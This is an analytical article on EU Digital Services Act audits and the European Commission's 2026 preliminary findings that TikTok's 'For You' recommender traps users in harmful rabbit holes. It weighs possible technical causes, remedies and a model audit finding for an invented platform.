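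KPMG, TikTok's auditor, wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to TikTok's recommenders. Without a full record of those changes, nobody could reliably compare TikTok's feed before and after a new safety measure. *Beyond the Checkbox* observes that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor acknowledged such limits, while other platforms passed their audits based on claims with little technical support. This difference gives audit firms a reason to be vague if they want to keep their clients happy.

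TikTok's auditor gave no opinion on systemic risk. Under guidance from an industry group, auditors often withhold judgement on obligations that the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received such disclaimers in the first round of audits. Albert objects that withholding judgement removes independent scrutiny where it is most needed.

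X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the guidance and issued negative opinions. Among other failures, it found basic gaps in X's assessment of how its recommenders influence systemic risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its conclusions where the Commission was investigating. The Commission had opened its inquiry in December 2023, and the part on systemic risk was still open two years later, when the Commission fined X for breaching transparency rules. FTI's criticism concerned what X had failed to assess, so it doesn't establish that X's objective, training or data caused a harm.

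The second round of audits reported better results. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. On the duty to mitigate risks, 30% of opinions were positive, 43% were positive with comments and 9% were negative, and in 17% of cases the auditors could not reach a conclusion. Auditors issued no negative opinions on the recommender rules, although many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight their parameters. KPMG has an interest in presenting the system as working, but it also reports that platforms have yet to link their mitigation measures to measurable controls. Without such controls, a positive opinion is weak evidence that a measure reduced anyone's exposure.

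### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that "rabbit hole effects" and behavioural addiction were part of the case from the start. A rabbit hole is a feed that shows more and more of one kind of video as the user watches.

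On 6 February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings on what it considers TikTok's addictive design, which includes infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. It concluded that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). At a press briefing that day, a Commission spokesman said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok, and blamed all four features (European Commission, *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026*, 2026). The figure doesn't show how much each feature contributes to that use. The Commission's suggested remedies also covered several features at once, including phasing out infinite scroll, adding screen-time breaks and changing the recommender (VideoWeek, 2026). TikTok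 called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

Separate preliminary findings on the protection of minors followed in July. The findings of 6 November 2026 deal with the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, and that this can do harm when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. In the press release, which Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes in full, the Commission writes that the system interprets repeatedly watching or liking such videos "as positive signs of interest". It adds that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because the algorithm prioritises viewing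 time.

The Commission accuses TikTok of not adequately assessing the risk of rabbit holes and of taking measures against them that do not work well enough. It suggests, for example, that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator, make controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, that they had obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, on the theory that such videos can do harm through repetition. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" option stopped working after a while. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the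 exact algorithm".

Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". The company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Officials also said the case had inspired a provision in the proposed KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

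### TikTok's own account of the risk

TikTok had already identified the problem in its 2025 risk assessment, under the name "Concentrated Content". Isola reports that the company rated the severity of its "Online Engagement Risks" as medium-high and their probability as likely. It rated the overall risk as medium-high before mitigation and medium afterwards. These ratings also cover extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, so they don't show how TikTok rates rabbit holes alone. ECNL (2026), a civil society group, found a similar gap where TikTok gave a medium rating for fundamental rights without including the underlying assessment.

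TikTok's main measure against rabbit holes is dispersion, which means spacing out or avoiding similar videos on themes that are harmless once but may be harmful when repeated many times. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists borderline extreme dieting and mental health narratives among these themes. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it allows.

TikTok supports its medium rating by citing how many videos it removed. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, it took down 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy after user reports, and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities. Isola points out that these figures can't measure dispersion, which applies to videos that TikTok permits. Removing forbidden videos doesn't change how many permitted videos about sadness a user sees in an evening.

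The figures for user controls have a similar weakness, because they count the people who tried a tool but don't measure whether it changed their feeds. By March 2025, 2,619,937 EU users had filtered out a hashtag or keyword, about 1.5% of the 170 million EU users the Commission counted in early 2026.

TikTok can measure the effects of its tools. Chapman and Steinberg compare its risk assessment with internal documents from American lawsuits. In one document, an executive was willing to accept a drop of up to 5% in time spent on the app from tools meant to limit screen time. For a teenager who uses the app for four hours a day, that is 12 minutes. A/B tests then found that the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Most of the released documents support the plaintiffs, and the companies say they haven't had a full chance to present their side. Still,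 under such a limit, TikTok would decide which safety tools to keep partly by how they affect engagement.

*TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on a sealed company document. In 2021, TikTok changed its recommender to stop feeds from filling with harmful content. It kept 10% of American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year to see whether the safer feed reduced engagement. If TikTok chose the 10% at random, comparing what the two groups saw would show how much the change reduced exposure to harmful content, but it would not test the underlying ranking objective.

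The document also describes a 16-year-old in the group without the safety change, who died by suicide in 2022. Of the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, 73% had themes that TikTok's rules allowed, such as sadness, and almost 10% broke the rules. These figures show how concentrated his feed became, but not what he would have seen with the safety change. The difference between the groups would give the change's average effect.

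### Which cause the evidence supports

The Commission's account implies that TikTok's objective is misspecified. A person in distress may watch a sad video to the end without wanting another one. If the system counts that viewing as interest and ranks videos by predicted viewing, more accurate predictions will produce more sad videos. Giving viewing time priority over "not interested" would also be a fault in the objective, because the objective sets how much each signal counts.

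But a feed could show more of whatever a user watches for other reasons. A recommender that ranked videos by user satisfaction would also respond to viewing if viewing helped it predict satisfaction. Wrong predictions, misleading autoplay records, a feedback loop or users' own searches could produce long runs of sad videos.

The weakness of the "not interested" button also has more than one possible cause. PCWPlus' *Pár perc alatt elbukhat a TikTok „Nem érdekel” gombja*, a Hungarian news report, describes a test by researchers at Northeastern University. Their automated accounts each watched more than 200 videos on a topic such as cooking, fitness or sports betting. One group then pressed "not interested" on the unwanted videos, while the other scrolled past them. The button reduced those videos for a time, but they could return within minutes once the accounts stopped pressing it. The test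 supports the Commission's description of the button but doesn't show whether the weights, the predictions or the shortlist is at fault.

Dispersion could fail because of poor labelling, which has little to do with the objective. If TikTok's classifier doesn't give the same theme label to a video about dieting and one about "what I eat in a day", the system won't space them out. Better labels would then help even if the ranking weights stayed the same.

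The Commission's own measurements are another source of uncertainty. It has sensibly kept its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this means outsiders can't check whether the tests reflected how real people use TikTok. The published findings also give neither a baseline nor an estimate of how much the design increases exposure.

The best test would randomly assign users to the current ranking formula or to one with no weight on viewing time, with the same candidates, predictions, filters and dispersion rules for both groups. If repeated exposure clearly fell without that weight, and the old predictions of viewing were accurate, this would support the Commission's explanation. If exposure hardly changed, investigators should look at the shortlist, the dispersion rules and the remaining signals, including likes.

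"Disabling viewing time" can mean several things, so the test has to specify which. TikTok could remove it from the ranking formula, which changes the objective. It could instead stop using a person's viewing history to predict likes and follows, which changes the model's inputs. Or it could stop training its shortlisting models on watched videos. If TikTok did all three at once, the experiment would show whether the combined change worked but not which part had been at fault.

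### Whether the legal case needs the cause

The Commission can probably prove its first charge without knowing the technical cause. Article 34 requires TikTok to properly examine how its recommender might lead people into rabbit holes. If TikTok failed to assess the sequences of videos users receive, that would be a breach whether the weights, the training or the logs produced those sequences.

The second charge, that dispersion is ineffective, involves a narrower causal claim. The Commission writes that the measures "do not sufficiently reduce" repetition, so it has to show that too much repetition remains when dispersion is switched on, not that dispersion has no effect. A test of the feed can establish this without access to the weights. Measuring how much dispersion reduces repetition would require a comparison with users who don't have it, such as TikTok's 2021 group.

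TikTok could reply that users choose these videos. That would not be a complete defence, but it could affect the remedy. If most exposure came from searches, an order to change the "For You" formula would achieve little, and TikTok could argue that the order was disproportionate.

The cause therefore matters most when the Commission decides what TikTok must change. For each cause, the table lists a remedy and a result that would show the remedy had failed.

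| Cause | Matching remedy | Sign that the remedy has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objective | Change the weights or how the formula combines predictions | Exposure returns after the models retrain |
| Feedback loop | Show some items at random and train on the responses | Exposure still grows faster in a retrained copy than in one trained without the loop |
| Chance in one training run | Train several copies and test each before release | New copies still differ widely in harmful exposure |
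| Faulty platform records | Correct the logs and retrain | Recorded interest still disagrees with users' survey answers |
| Failed dispersion | Improve the theme labels or lower the repetition limit | Users still receive long runs on one theme |
| Users' own demand | Offer working controls, limit repetition and direct people to help | Exposure moves from the feed to search |

Some remedies work for more than one cause. Removing viewing time from the formula would help whether TikTok gives it too much weight or autoplay makes the records of it unreliable. The Commission could therefore reasonably order this change before determining which explanation is right. However, the change might not fix the "not interested" button, which may fail at an earlier stage.

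### A model finding

The finding below is for an invented video platform that agreed to run the ranking test, and covers adults who had recently watched several videos about sadness or body image. Before the test, the auditor defined heavy repetition as a day when these themes filled more than 30% of the feed. The auditor counted users who had at least five such days in four weeks.

| Part of the finding | What the auditor writes |
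|---|---|
| Harm | Under the current formula, 12.0% of these users received heavy repetition. The test measured exposure, not its effect on mental health. |
| Baseline | The same candidates, predictions and filters, with the weight on viewing time set to zero. The platform assigned 10,000 users at random to each formula. |
| Size and uncertainty | Heavy repetition affected 7.0% of users under the baseline, a difference of 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 5.8). A second copy of the current system, trained with a different random seed, gave 11.6%. |
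| Cause supported | A misspecified objective. The platform promises a feed that reflects what users want, but most of those surveyed wanted fewer of these videos. The model predicted that users would finish 46% of them, and the log shows 45%. |
| Causes not excluded | Unattended plays may have inflated the log. Users' own demand, the supply of videos and earlier feedback loops may explain some of the remaining 7.0%. |
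| Data lacking | Records of whether anyone was watching, survey answers from people who had left, and results for users under 18. |
| Matching remedy | Set the weight on viewing time to zero for this group of users. |
| Check after the remedy | Measure heavy repetition again after three months of normal retraining, along with searches for the same themes. Require further changes if more than 8% of users are still affected. |

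The auditor can't rule out faulty records even though the predictions look accurate, because the predictions and the 45% come from the same log. If nobody was watching during a fifth of the recorded complete plays, the true rate would be 36%, and the model would still seem accurate. Surveying a random sample of viewers soon after a video played would help show whether the records are faulty. The remedy can be applied before then, since removing the weight reduced exposure whether or not they are.

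The finding gives the effect of one change but not how much of the 12.0% each cause contributed. The remedy is limited to the change the platform tested, so the regulator has direct evidence of its likely initial effect. Only the later check can show whether the improvement lasts.

A control group would make that check more reliable, but it would also leave some people with the more harmful feed, as TikTok's control group did for up to a year. Instead, the platform could move everyone to the new formula in random order over eight weeks. The auditor could compare people who already had it with those still waiting, and stop the comparison early if the benefit was clear. After eight weeks, nobody would be left to compare with, so the three-month result would be weaker evidence about the cause. The auditor could still use automated accounts to check whether long runs of similar videos had come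 back.
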